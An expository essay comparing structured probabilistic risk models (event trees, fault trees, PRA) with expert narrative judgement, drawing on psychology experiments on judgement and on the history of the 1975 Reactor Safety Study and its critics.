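# Structured risk models and expert narrative in judging the risks of new technologies

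## What the two methods are and how they can be compared

Risk assessment means judging, before an activity goes ahead, what harm it could cause and how likely that harm is. For an established technology, assessors can rely largely on the accident record. Insurers know roughly how many cars will crash next year because they know how many crashed last year. A new technology has no such record, so decision-makers must judge its risks in other ways.

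A regulator may have to decide this year whether to license the first power reactor of a new design. No reactor of this kind has run, so there are no accidents to count. The regulator still has some evidence, because similar pumps and valves have worked elsewhere. Paté-Cornell (2025) recounts in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that the designers of the first nuclear power plants drew on the US Navy's experience with submarine reactors. Rejecting the new reactor would not avoid risk, because whatever generates the electricity instead will have risks too. Developers of advanced AI also lack historical data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons why the effects of AI are so uncertain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless calls on developers to model the risks.

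The regulator could ask engineers who know reactors to write down what could go wrong and how serious it would be. This is an expert narrative, a prose judgement reached without a formal calculation. The regulator could instead commission a structured risk model, which sets out accident pathways and the links between their steps, usually with probabilities. A structured risk model that estimates how often accidents of each size will happen is called a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

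Most assessments fall between the two. With a checklist, the expert covers a fixed set of topics but uses judgement to weigh them. In a risk matrix, the expert places each danger on a grid, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The British government's National Risk Register uses one to compare pandemics with cyberattacks, and Touzet and colleagues class it as semi-quantitative. In assessments closer to a structured model, experts state a probability for a whole accident without modelling how it would happen. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty.

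A single scale combines structure and the use of numbers, which can vary independently. An engineer can draw every accident pathway without assigning any probabilities, or put the chance of an accident at "one in a thousand" without having any pathway in mind. If a study finds an advantage at one end of the scale, that advantage may come from structure alone or from numbers alone.

### Three questions about risk

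Both methods are attempts to answer the same questions. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave them the form that engineers still use: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each possible accident becomes a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

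They objected to the common shortcut of defining risk as probability times consequence. An activity that kills one person every year has the same product as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, but few governments would treat the two alike. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has used the triplet ever since, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide for the agency by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016). Some of the NRC's own documents still use the product, because it is easy to compare with a numerical safety goal.

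Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" to mean a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. They used "frequency" to mean a count from repeated trials, real or imagined. This distinction lets an analyst put a number on the risk of a reactor that has never run, but that number can be an expert's opinion expressed in numerical form.

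The three questions, what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow, can all be answered in words. An engineer might write that a storm could cut the plant off from the grid; that the two emergency pumps would then almost certainly work, since the crew tests them every month; and that if both failed, the fuel would overheat and the nearest town might have to evacuate. Paté-Cornell objects to relying on words alone because they give no rational way to compare one risk with another, and because qualitative analysis generally overlooks dependencies, where one event makes another more likely.

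The complaint about comparison is well supported. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of research on expert judgement in safety, point out that people read phrases such as "medium likelihood" so differently that two experts who choose the same phrase probably mean different things. The complaint about dependencies is weaker, at least in principle. An engineer can write that both pumps are in the same basement and that a flood would stop them together, although nothing about writing in prose prompts the engineer to consider this.

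### Event trees and fault trees

A structured risk model does prompt it, by making the analyst fill in each link. Suppose that the reactor loses outside power 0.1 times a year on average. Two emergency pumps can then cool the fuel. Either is enough alone, and each fails with probability 0.01. An event tree is a diagram that starts from a first failure and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works or fails. Here it starts from the loss of power and branches at pump A and, if pump A fails, at pump B. The analyst multiplies the frequency of power loss by the probabilities along each path.

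| Path after power is lost | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Pump A fails, pump B works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both pumps fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The bottom row is the accident, which happens on average once in 100,000 years of operation, though it could happen in the first year. Each path is also a short narrative with a frequency. Siu and colleagues call each scenario a "story" that plant staff can follow without being specialists in modelling.

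A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted outcome, here "neither pump delivers water", back to the combinations of failures that cause it. Both pumps have to fail, so the top of the tree is an AND gate, where the analyst multiplies the pumps' failure probabilities. Below each pump is an OR gate, because any one of several faults will stop it: perhaps the motor does not start (0.004), a valve sticks (0.005), or someone has left the pump switched off after maintenance (0.001). Because these probabilities are small, the analyst can add them to get the 0.01 used in the event tree.

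Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is legitimate only if the pumps fail independently. In general, the probability that both pumps fail is the probability that A fails times the probability that B fails *given that A has failed*. One flood or careless repair can disable both pumps, which is called a common-cause failure. If B therefore has a 0.1 chance of failing when A fails, the accident becomes ten times as frequent.

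### Where the number can go wrong

The NRC's 2017 guidance on uncertainty in PRA sorts the uncertainties that come from lack of knowledge into three kinds, and the pump example shows how much they differ in size.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the input numbers. For example, each pump's failure probability could be from 0.003 to 0.03. Both pumps are of the same make, so an error in this number applies to both, and the accident frequency could be from 0.0000009 to 0.00009 a year, a hundredfold range.

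Model uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, where several approaches are defensible and none is clearly more correct. The NRC gives the example of engineers unsure whether an emergency requires one pump or two. If it requires two, the failure of either is enough to cause the accident, so the AND gate at the top of the fault tree becomes an OR gate. The estimate then rises to about 0.002 a year, which is two hundred times the original figure and well outside the range produced by doubt about the pumps' reliability.

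Completeness uncertainty is doubt about pathways that the model leaves out. Analysts omit some knowingly, for instance when a plant has no earthquake analysis yet. They also usually leave out the effects of ageing and of how the organisation is run, and the NRC notes that there is no agreed method for including them. Other pathways are missing because nobody has thought of them. Kaplan and Garrick took seriously the objection that any list of scenarios is finite and may leave some out. They answered it by adding one more line to the list, called "other", and estimating its frequency from the fact that no such scenario has happened so far.

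But this fact is of little use for a new technology. Even 500 accident-free years are compatible, at the conventional 95 per cent confidence level, with an unlisted accident about every 170 years, 600 times as often as the accident in the tree. Any tighter estimate has to rely on what the analyst believed beforehand, which is also expert judgement.

Analysts have mature methods for handling parameter uncertainty. They give each input a probability distribution and carry the distributions through the calculation. According to the NRC, they typically handle the other two kinds of uncertainty less formally, by choosing one modelling approach and trying out alternatives, or by relying on safety margins against the unknown. A published range may therefore cover only the uncertainty that is easiest to compute. This is one source of false precision, which means stating a number more exactly, or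 with a narrower range, than the evidence supports.

*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) brings together benchmark exercises that show how large the hidden part can be. Several teams received the same source data and estimated the likelihood of the same event, deaths among the public from a gas release. Their answers commonly differed by a factor of a thousand, and at the extreme by a factor of a million, a spread that a client who hired only one team would not have seen. The teams were free to choose their methods, so the spread includes differences in modelling as well as in skill.

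### What "better" can mean

Based on those exercises, Rae and colleagues reject the claim that quantified assessments give an accurate figure for total risk. They also consider two weaker claims. They find it plausible but untested that putting numbers on risks improves safety more than similar work without numbers would. They accept that it does some good, but doubt that this alone would justify the expense. Still, they think the method, done well, probably helps people design safer systems.

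So a verdict on models and narratives depends on what someone wants from them. If the regulator wants to compare the reactor's accident frequency with a legal limit, the probabilities have to be accurate. Rae and Alexander illustrate this with a jar of 250 marbles. A guess of 240 is more accurate than a guess of 230. Someone who gives ranges they are 90 per cent sure of is overconfident if fewer than 90 per cent of those ranges contain the true number. For events that either happen or do not, calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 80 per cent of the things a forecaster calls 80 per cent likely should occur.

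The Brier score summarizes a forecaster's record in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If eight of ten rocket launches succeed, a forecaster who gave every launch a 0.8 chance of success is perfectly calibrated and scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.16. Saying 0.95 every time would have scored 0.18, and saying 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. But a forecaster who gave 0.9 to each launch that succeeded and 0.2 to each that failed would score 0.016. Forecasters therefore improve their scores much more by telling likely successes from likely failures than by calibration alone.

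An engineer with money to fix only one weakness needs the risks ranked correctly. The ranking stays the same if every estimate is ten times too low, but it can change if only some of them are. Estimates are also used to compare options. In the example, adding a third pump cuts the calculated frequency to 0.0000001 a year. Prose cannot give such a precise answer, but the figure is badly wrong if the new pump stands in the same basement as the others.

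The two methods can also be compared by how well they find pathways to harm that nobody had considered. Siu and colleagues argue that models help here because they generate combinations of failures that brainstorming would miss. But Rae and Alexander cite evidence that experts tend to structure a problem around the numbers they have and leave out what is hard to quantify. This would favour written narrative for dangers such as bad management.

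Perhaps the strongest argument for models is that readers can check them. A reader who doubts a model's figure of 0.01 can change it and see how the result changes, but can only disagree with an expert's "almost certainly". This advantage exists only if the model's makers have written down their data and assumptions. Rae and colleagues give assessments without such a record their lowest quality level, because nobody can tell whether the work was sound.

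### Why direct tests are rare

Accuracy is the easiest of these qualities to define but the hardest to observe, because accidents are rare. Rae and colleagues point out that if the estimated rate is one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident at the plant are negligible evidence that the estimate was right. A plant a thousand times more dangerous would still have a 96 per cent chance of going that long without one. The Brier score doesn't help either, because after those forty years an annual forecast of one in a thousand and an annual forecast of one in a million would both score almost exactly zero.

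An actual accident provides more evidence, though how much is open to argument. Siu and colleagues hold that PRAs do not predict the future, just as the odds on two dice do not predict the next roll, and that an accident along a path the model rated as unlikely does not necessarily show that the model was wrong. They are right about a single accident, but their view leaves few ways to use experience as evidence against a model unless someone compares the accident's causes in detail with those in the model, as they recommend.

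Experts who judge risks through narrative face the same lack of feedback. People become expert by practising a task and finding out how they did, and Rae and Alexander conclude that forecasters who never find out do not gain skill from experience. Studies comparing experts with lay people mostly do not establish whether experts judge risks more accurately. Rowe and Wright reviewed nine of these studies in 2001 and found that they showed only that the two groups' estimates differed, not whose were accurate.

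The ideal experiment would run many copies of the same project, assess some with a model and some without, and track them all for thirty years, which nobody can do with reactors. When Rae and colleagues searched the literature for evidence on whether quantified assessment does what its users claim, they found very little, and no controlled comparison with unquantified methods. The two methods are also hard to separate in practice, because analysts usually use a model and expert judgement together, and most models of new technologies take many of their inputs from experts.

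Researchers can test pieces of the question, using events common enough for people's judgments to be scored. For example, they can test whether people judge better after splitting a problem into parts, as every event tree requires. Splitting may help because errors in the parts may cancel out and each specialist can estimate within a familiar area, but the split itself may be wrong, or the experts may misunderstand which part they are estimating. Rae and Alexander describe the evidence as mixed.

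## Experiments on formulas, stories and decomposition, 1954–2000

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas before engineers had built a full risk model of a reactor. In 1954 Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about twenty studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same outcomes. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the expert. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes a typical task, which was to use numbers such as graduate entrance examination scores to predict how professors would rate new PhDs.

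These contests tested only one part of an expert's work, combining data that has already been collected. *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes two ways of doing this. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, produces the answer. The data can include an interviewer's ratings, so a formula may win using an expert's own observations.

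*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove and four colleagues, provides the fullest count, pooling 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the expert in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, roughly half, they were about equally accurate. The formula's average advantage was about 10 per cent. Statistical methods also did better in 67 studies of mental health practitioners alone, drawn from a 56-year period, with a 13 per cent advantage in the most stringent comparisons.

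Most of these formulas give each predictor a weight and add up the results. Dawes calls such a formula a proper linear model when its weights are the ones that best fit a set of past cases. He found that much cruder weights also beat intuition, even when every predictor counts the same. He had already reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that formulas with random weights outdid judges, as long as each predictor pushed the forecast in the right direction.

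*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells Dawes's example of a formula for happy marriages, which subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. In one data set, all 12 unhappy couples had a negative score and 28 of 30 happy couples had a positive one. The samples were small, though later small studies had similar results.

Equal weights do well partly because predictors overlap. Suppose two test scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the best formula puts 70 per cent of the weight on one and 30 per cent on the other. Forecasts from a plain average of the two scores will still correlate at 0.97 with those from the best formula. Fitted weights also pick up quirks of the cases used to fit them. This is why equal weights are often better for new cases, according to a passage from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that the mathematician John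 D. Cook quotes on his blog.

These comparisons of formulas with experts relied on records of outcomes, which a new technology lacks. Universities admit students every year and later find out how they did, so researchers can choose predictors, fit weights and score both the formula and the experts. Equal weights remove the need for fitting, and Dawes discusses using them to choose a bullet for the Denver police, where no record of outcomes could settle how much each consideration should count. But someone still has to pick the right predictors, and nobody can check that choice for the first reactor of its kind.

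Event trees also differ from weighted sums in how errors affect the result. In a weighted sum, the other predictors dilute a mistake in one weight. An event tree multiplies its probabilities, so a mistake in one changes the result by the same factor, and an analyst who doubles each of five probabilities along a path multiplies the estimated frequency of the accident by 32. Meehl's evidence is a good reason to let a fixed rule combine experts' judgements, but a much weaker reason to trust the output of any particular tree.

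### Why detailed stories persuade

Adding an event to a scenario can never make the scenario more probable. A storm that cuts off a plant's power and floods its pumps cannot be more likely than a storm that cuts off the power. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often break it, an error now known as the conjunction fallacy.

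In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, Linda is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group, 57 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training in statistics helped, but 36 per cent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same error.

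Knowing the subject matter did little to prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. With blood clots in the lung, for instance, shortness of breath is common and partial paralysis is rare. On average across five such problems, 91 per cent of the physicians ranked the rare symptom together with a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone. When the researchers pointed out the error to another group of physicians, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

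The experiment closest to risk assessment took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations. The geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by large factors, was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, more than three times as high. Students showed a similar pattern when judging a disaster, giving 2.2 per cent to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1 per cent to such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

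No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. At least one of the averages must be wrong, but the experiment cannot show which. The Polish scenario may have made a remote event seem too likely, or reminded people of a real danger that the other group had missed.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely the outcome is given its cause, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the whole story. Suppose an invasion has a 2 per cent chance of happening, and a 20 per cent chance of leading to a suspension of relations if it does. The full scenario has a probability of 0.4 per cent, but the 20 per cent makes the story feel plausible. An event tree guards against this because the analyst has to write down the 2 per cent and multiply.

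Stories can also make a danger look too small. A plan whose ten steps each have a 95 per cent chance of working sounds safe because no single way for it to fail makes a convincing story, but it will fail about 40 per cent of the time if the steps are independent. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios had uses, such as stimulating the imagination or establishing that something could happen, but objected to using them as the main way to set probabilities.

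The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks the error is less fundamental than this. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins's commentary on the two sides' 1996 exchange, sets out Gigerenzer's case that many such biases disappear when the question is about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked instead for the number of men out of 100, only 25 per cent did. In 2001 Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed about this, ran experiments with Barbara Mellers as neutral arbiter and still found conjunction errors with some frequency wordings.

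A risk assessor can use this by asking in how many of 1,000 reactor-years a pump would fail. This is harder for a break in diplomatic relations in one particular year, because the 1,000 repetitions are imaginary.

### Why trees mislead too

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein point out that hazards such as nuclear power were so new that assessors had to rely on fault trees instead of experience, and that someone had to use "educated intuition" to decide what went into each tree. Two years earlier, the same three psychologists had published an experiment on what happens when a fault tree leaves things out.

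The researchers used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches, each with more detailed causes beneath it, and a seventh branch called "all other problems". Two other groups each saw a version with three of the six branches missing. Participants divided 100 failed starts among the branches they saw. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

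If people had noticed the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". The figures are average percentages of failures.

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | No starting, ignition or mischief branch (29 people) | No battery, fuel or engine branch (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
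| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. One group assigned only 16 per cent of it to "all other problems", and the other group 28 per cent. A second study repeated the result and also found, more worryingly, that people who saw a pruned tree gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall.

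The researchers then tested professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Those who saw a pruned tree put 21.5 per cent under "all other problems", while the answers of those who saw the full tree implied 44.1 per cent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to that category, though the two groups had only 13 and 16 members. Even so, they overlooked more than half of the gap in a machine they repaired for a living, and nobody has that kind of experience with a new technology.

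The same research programme found another effect of how a tree is drawn, described in Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), a contractor's report for the US Defense Department's research agency. People gave a branch more importance when they saw it as two separate branches. Adding detail within the branches made relatively little difference.

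Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the pruned-tree effect. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so put it under one that remains. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The remedy depends on the explanation. Brainstorming would help with forgotten causes but would do little for a reader who assumes an official diagram is complete.

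In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such effects in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. If s(H) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis H, and s(A) the strength for its alternative A, then the judged probability is:

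P(H, A) = s(H) ÷ [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose "the pump fails" brings to mind 2 units of support, and "the pump works" brings to mind 8. The judged chance of failure is 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent. The analyst then unpacks failure into a dead motor, a stuck valve, a switch left off and any other fault. Together these bring to mind 3 units, so the judged chance rises to 3 ÷ 11, or 27 per cent, although nothing about the pump has changed.

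Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and "none of the above" averaged 50 per cent. The other half saw three more diagnoses by name. Those three and "none of the above" came to 69 per cent in total, although they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

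In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one possible outcome for a man who had had a heart attack. The average estimates were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 per cent for dying later within a year, 55 per cent for living between one and ten years, and 69 per cent for living longer. Only one of these outcomes can happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 164 per cent. When medical students considered only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay and dying during it, their estimates added up to 99 per cent.

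Later work complicates the theory. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that judged probabilities can add up to less than 100 per cent as well as more, and they cite earlier evidence that the total can fall short even when there are only two possibilities. Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that unpacking an event into untypical examples can make it seem less likely. A tree that lists many unusual accidents might therefore lead readers to judge an accident less likely.

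Support theory also leaves open whether estimates are more accurate before or after unpacking. Unpacking can correct an estimate that was too low because people forgot some possibilities, but it can also push a reasonable estimate too high. In the heart-attack study, every group's estimate exceeded the frequencies in the medical literature, but no such literature exists for a new technology. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, which resembles the written techniques that researchers have tested on intelligence analysts. A fault tree that followed this advice would not list twelve kinds of pump failure while grouping all human error in a single box.

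### When splitting an estimate helps

These experiments show that splitting a problem changes people's answers, but testing whether it improves them requires questions with known answers. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied estimates that people build by multiplying parts. For example, someone could estimate how much petrol a country's cars burn in a year by multiplying the number of cars by the distance each one travels and the fuel it uses per kilometre.

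MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting a problem into parts to help only when the answer was extreme and people were very unsure of it. They first reanalysed two published studies, in which splitting improved accuracy on the nine problems of that kind but not on the other six. They then ran their own experiments on ten problems, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made estimates worse on the other problems.

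The reason is how errors combine. Suppose people's direct guesses at the petrol figure are typically wrong by a factor of 100, but their guesses at each of the three parts are wrong by only a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, they will tend to partly cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 7. Splitting the estimate makes these people much more accurate, but it would make people less accurate if their direct guesses were already within a factor of 3.

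If three estimates are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, their product is wrong by a factor of 27. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to such correlated errors. They are a danger for anyone who multiplies a chain of probabilities, as in some arguments about advanced AI. For example, an engineer who is too optimistic about one safeguard may well be too optimistic about the next.

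Accident frequencies are extreme and uncertain, so this evidence suggests they are good candidates for splitting, although the review mainly concerns very large numbers, in the millions or more, and unfamiliar units. It also assumes that people can estimate the parts more easily than the whole. That is reasonable for the failure rate of a pump with a long service record in other plants, but doubtful for the chance that operators will misread an instrument panel nobody has used before, which may be as hard to judge as the chance of the accident itself.

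## The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island, 1957–1979

### Credible accidents without probabilities

Nuclear engineers had to judge the risk of an accident that had not yet happened at any power reactor. They first tried to limit the danger by keeping people away from reactors. In the late 1940s a safety committee at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, proposed a formula for the radius in miles within which nobody should live: 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. For a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the weapons site in Washington State, the radius was five miles. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history for the NRC, recounts that the formula proved unworkable even on that large and isolated site.

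Designers came to rely on the "maximum credible accident". They listed the failures that seemed credible, such as a burst coolant pipe or a loss of outside power, and gave the plant enough safety equipment to cope with each. They did not have to design for events they considered possible but not credible, such as a meteorite strike. Engineers could calculate how a given accident would unfold, but they relied on expert narrative to judge how likely it was. The method gave designers a clear target but no way to add up the risk from everything on the list, or to compare it with the risk from everything they had left off.

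Early attempts to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster went badly. In 1953 the director of statistics at General Electric, which ran Hanford, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields.

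In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, which estimated the most harm that an accident at a large power reactor could do. Congress wanted an upper limit because it was planning a compensation scheme. Some of the experts consulted for the report refused to give a probability, because a number would suggest that the probability could be known. An update in 1965 estimated worse consequences because reactors had grown. To put these consequences in context, the AEC hired a contractor, which estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10¹⁶ a year. The lower figure implies that a reactor would have one such accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC did not believe these estimates, blamed them on the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, and shelved the update.

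In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see it. The AEC refused, but promised a new study. By then engineers had fault trees, which had proved useful in the Minuteman missile programme, although NASA was losing faith in them because its own results were so uncertain. Tom Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study*, on the agency's blog, that some AEC officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe.

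### How the team built its model

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, covers two plants in detail, Surry and Peach Bottom, one for each of the main American reactor designs. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission managed it from day to day. About 60 people spent three years on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of reactors in January 1975 and published the study that October.

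The team had planned to use fault trees alone. These worked well for a single system, such as the emergency cooling, but poorly for an accident involving several systems that affect one another. So the analysts drew event trees first. In a simplified example from the report, a large pipe breaks, and the outcome depends on four things: electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment itself. If each can work or fail, there are 16 paths. But without electricity none of the other three can work, so seven of the eight paths that follow a power failure are impossible, which leaves nine. The analysts also gave the same system different failure probabilities on different paths, because whatever disabled one system may have weakened the next.

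Fault trees then supplied those probabilities. The analysts divided each system's failure into smaller ones until they reached parts whose failures somebody had counted.

A few hundred reactor-years of operation had produced too few failures to estimate rates from, so the team took most of its failure rates from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants, where similar pumps and valves had run for much longer. Specialists then raised the rates for parts that would have to work in hot steam and radiation, and the team added estimates for errors by operators and maintenance crews. The uncertainty ranges for most component rates spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and a few spanned a factor of 1,000. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to estimate the uncertainty in each system's failure probability.

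Rasmussen's team argued that large errors matter less in reactor risk estimates than in ordinary reliability engineering, because an estimate of a very small risk can be ten times too low and still be useful. That is true when comparing the risks of reactors and cars, but not when checking whether a plant meets a numerical limit.

The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. These probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the range for one reactor was 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. To estimate casualties, the team used 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and nearby population. It expected the most likely core melt to kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building would hold for some time and most of the radioactive material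 would settle inside it or in the soil beneath. The team therefore judged meltdowns to be more likely than experts had expected, but usually much less harmful than many people had thought.

### Comparing reactors with meteorites

A short executive summary set these results beside more familiar dangers. The figures below are its estimates for the whole United States.

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
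|---|---|---|
| Air crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 25 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The table's layout does not distinguish between two kinds of evidence. The air-crash figure for 100 deaths is based on records of many past crashes, while the reactor figures are based on a model of an accident that had never happened.

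The reactor figures also count only people who would die within about a year. The same summary includes an accident with a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance at any one reactor. The team expected fewer than ten early deaths from it, but about 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades, or several thousand in all. The charts therefore left out most of the harm. The team defended this in a footnote, saying that nobody had data on the long-term effects of the other hazards, so only early deaths could be compared like for like.

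Reviewers of the draft had asked the team to at least label the charts "early fatalities", but it had not done so. This was one of many complaints that reached Congress, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts, including earlier critics and defenders of the work, to review the whole study under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the missing label "egregious". They described the summary as soothing in tone and a poor guide to the full report, though it was by far the most widely read part.

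### When safeguards fail together

The panel's most technical objection concerned common-cause failures, which Rasmussen's team itself called the most uncertain area of its work. The earlier example of two emergency pumps shows how much these failures matter. Each pump fails with probability 0.01, and if they fail independently, the accident happens 0.00001 times a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of pump failures hit both pumps at once, perhaps because of a flood or a faulty maintenance instruction. The 0.01 splits into 0.001 for a shared failure and 0.009 for a failure of one pump alone. The plant loses both pumps if the shared failure happens or if two separate failures coincide:

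0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108

With 0.1 power losses a year, that gives about 0.0001 accidents a year. The rate has risen about elevenfold, from one accident in 100,000 years to one in roughly 9,000, although neither pump has become less reliable. The shared failure accounts for more than nine-tenths of the new rate.

Adding backup equipment increases the error that comes from assuming pumps fail independently. A third pump in the same basement would cut the calculated failure rate a hundredfold, but if the flood stops all three, the true rate is still about 0.0001, a thousand times the calculated rate.

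Rasmussen's team traced many shared causes through its trees. Where it could not calculate their effect, it worked out a low and a high estimate and took the square root of their product. Lewis and colleagues followed this through for three neighbouring control rods, which enter the core to stop the chain reaction. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². For the high estimate, the team assumed that in 1 per cent of the cases where one rod fails, all of them fail, which gives 10⁻⁶. The result was:

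√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The panel wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The low estimate was absurd, and nobody had a reason to think that the truth lay midway between the low and high estimates on a logarithmic scale. Their ordinary average is about 500 times higher than the formula's result. The formula also gives an answer a hundred times lower for four rods than for three, even if the chance of a shared failure stays the same.

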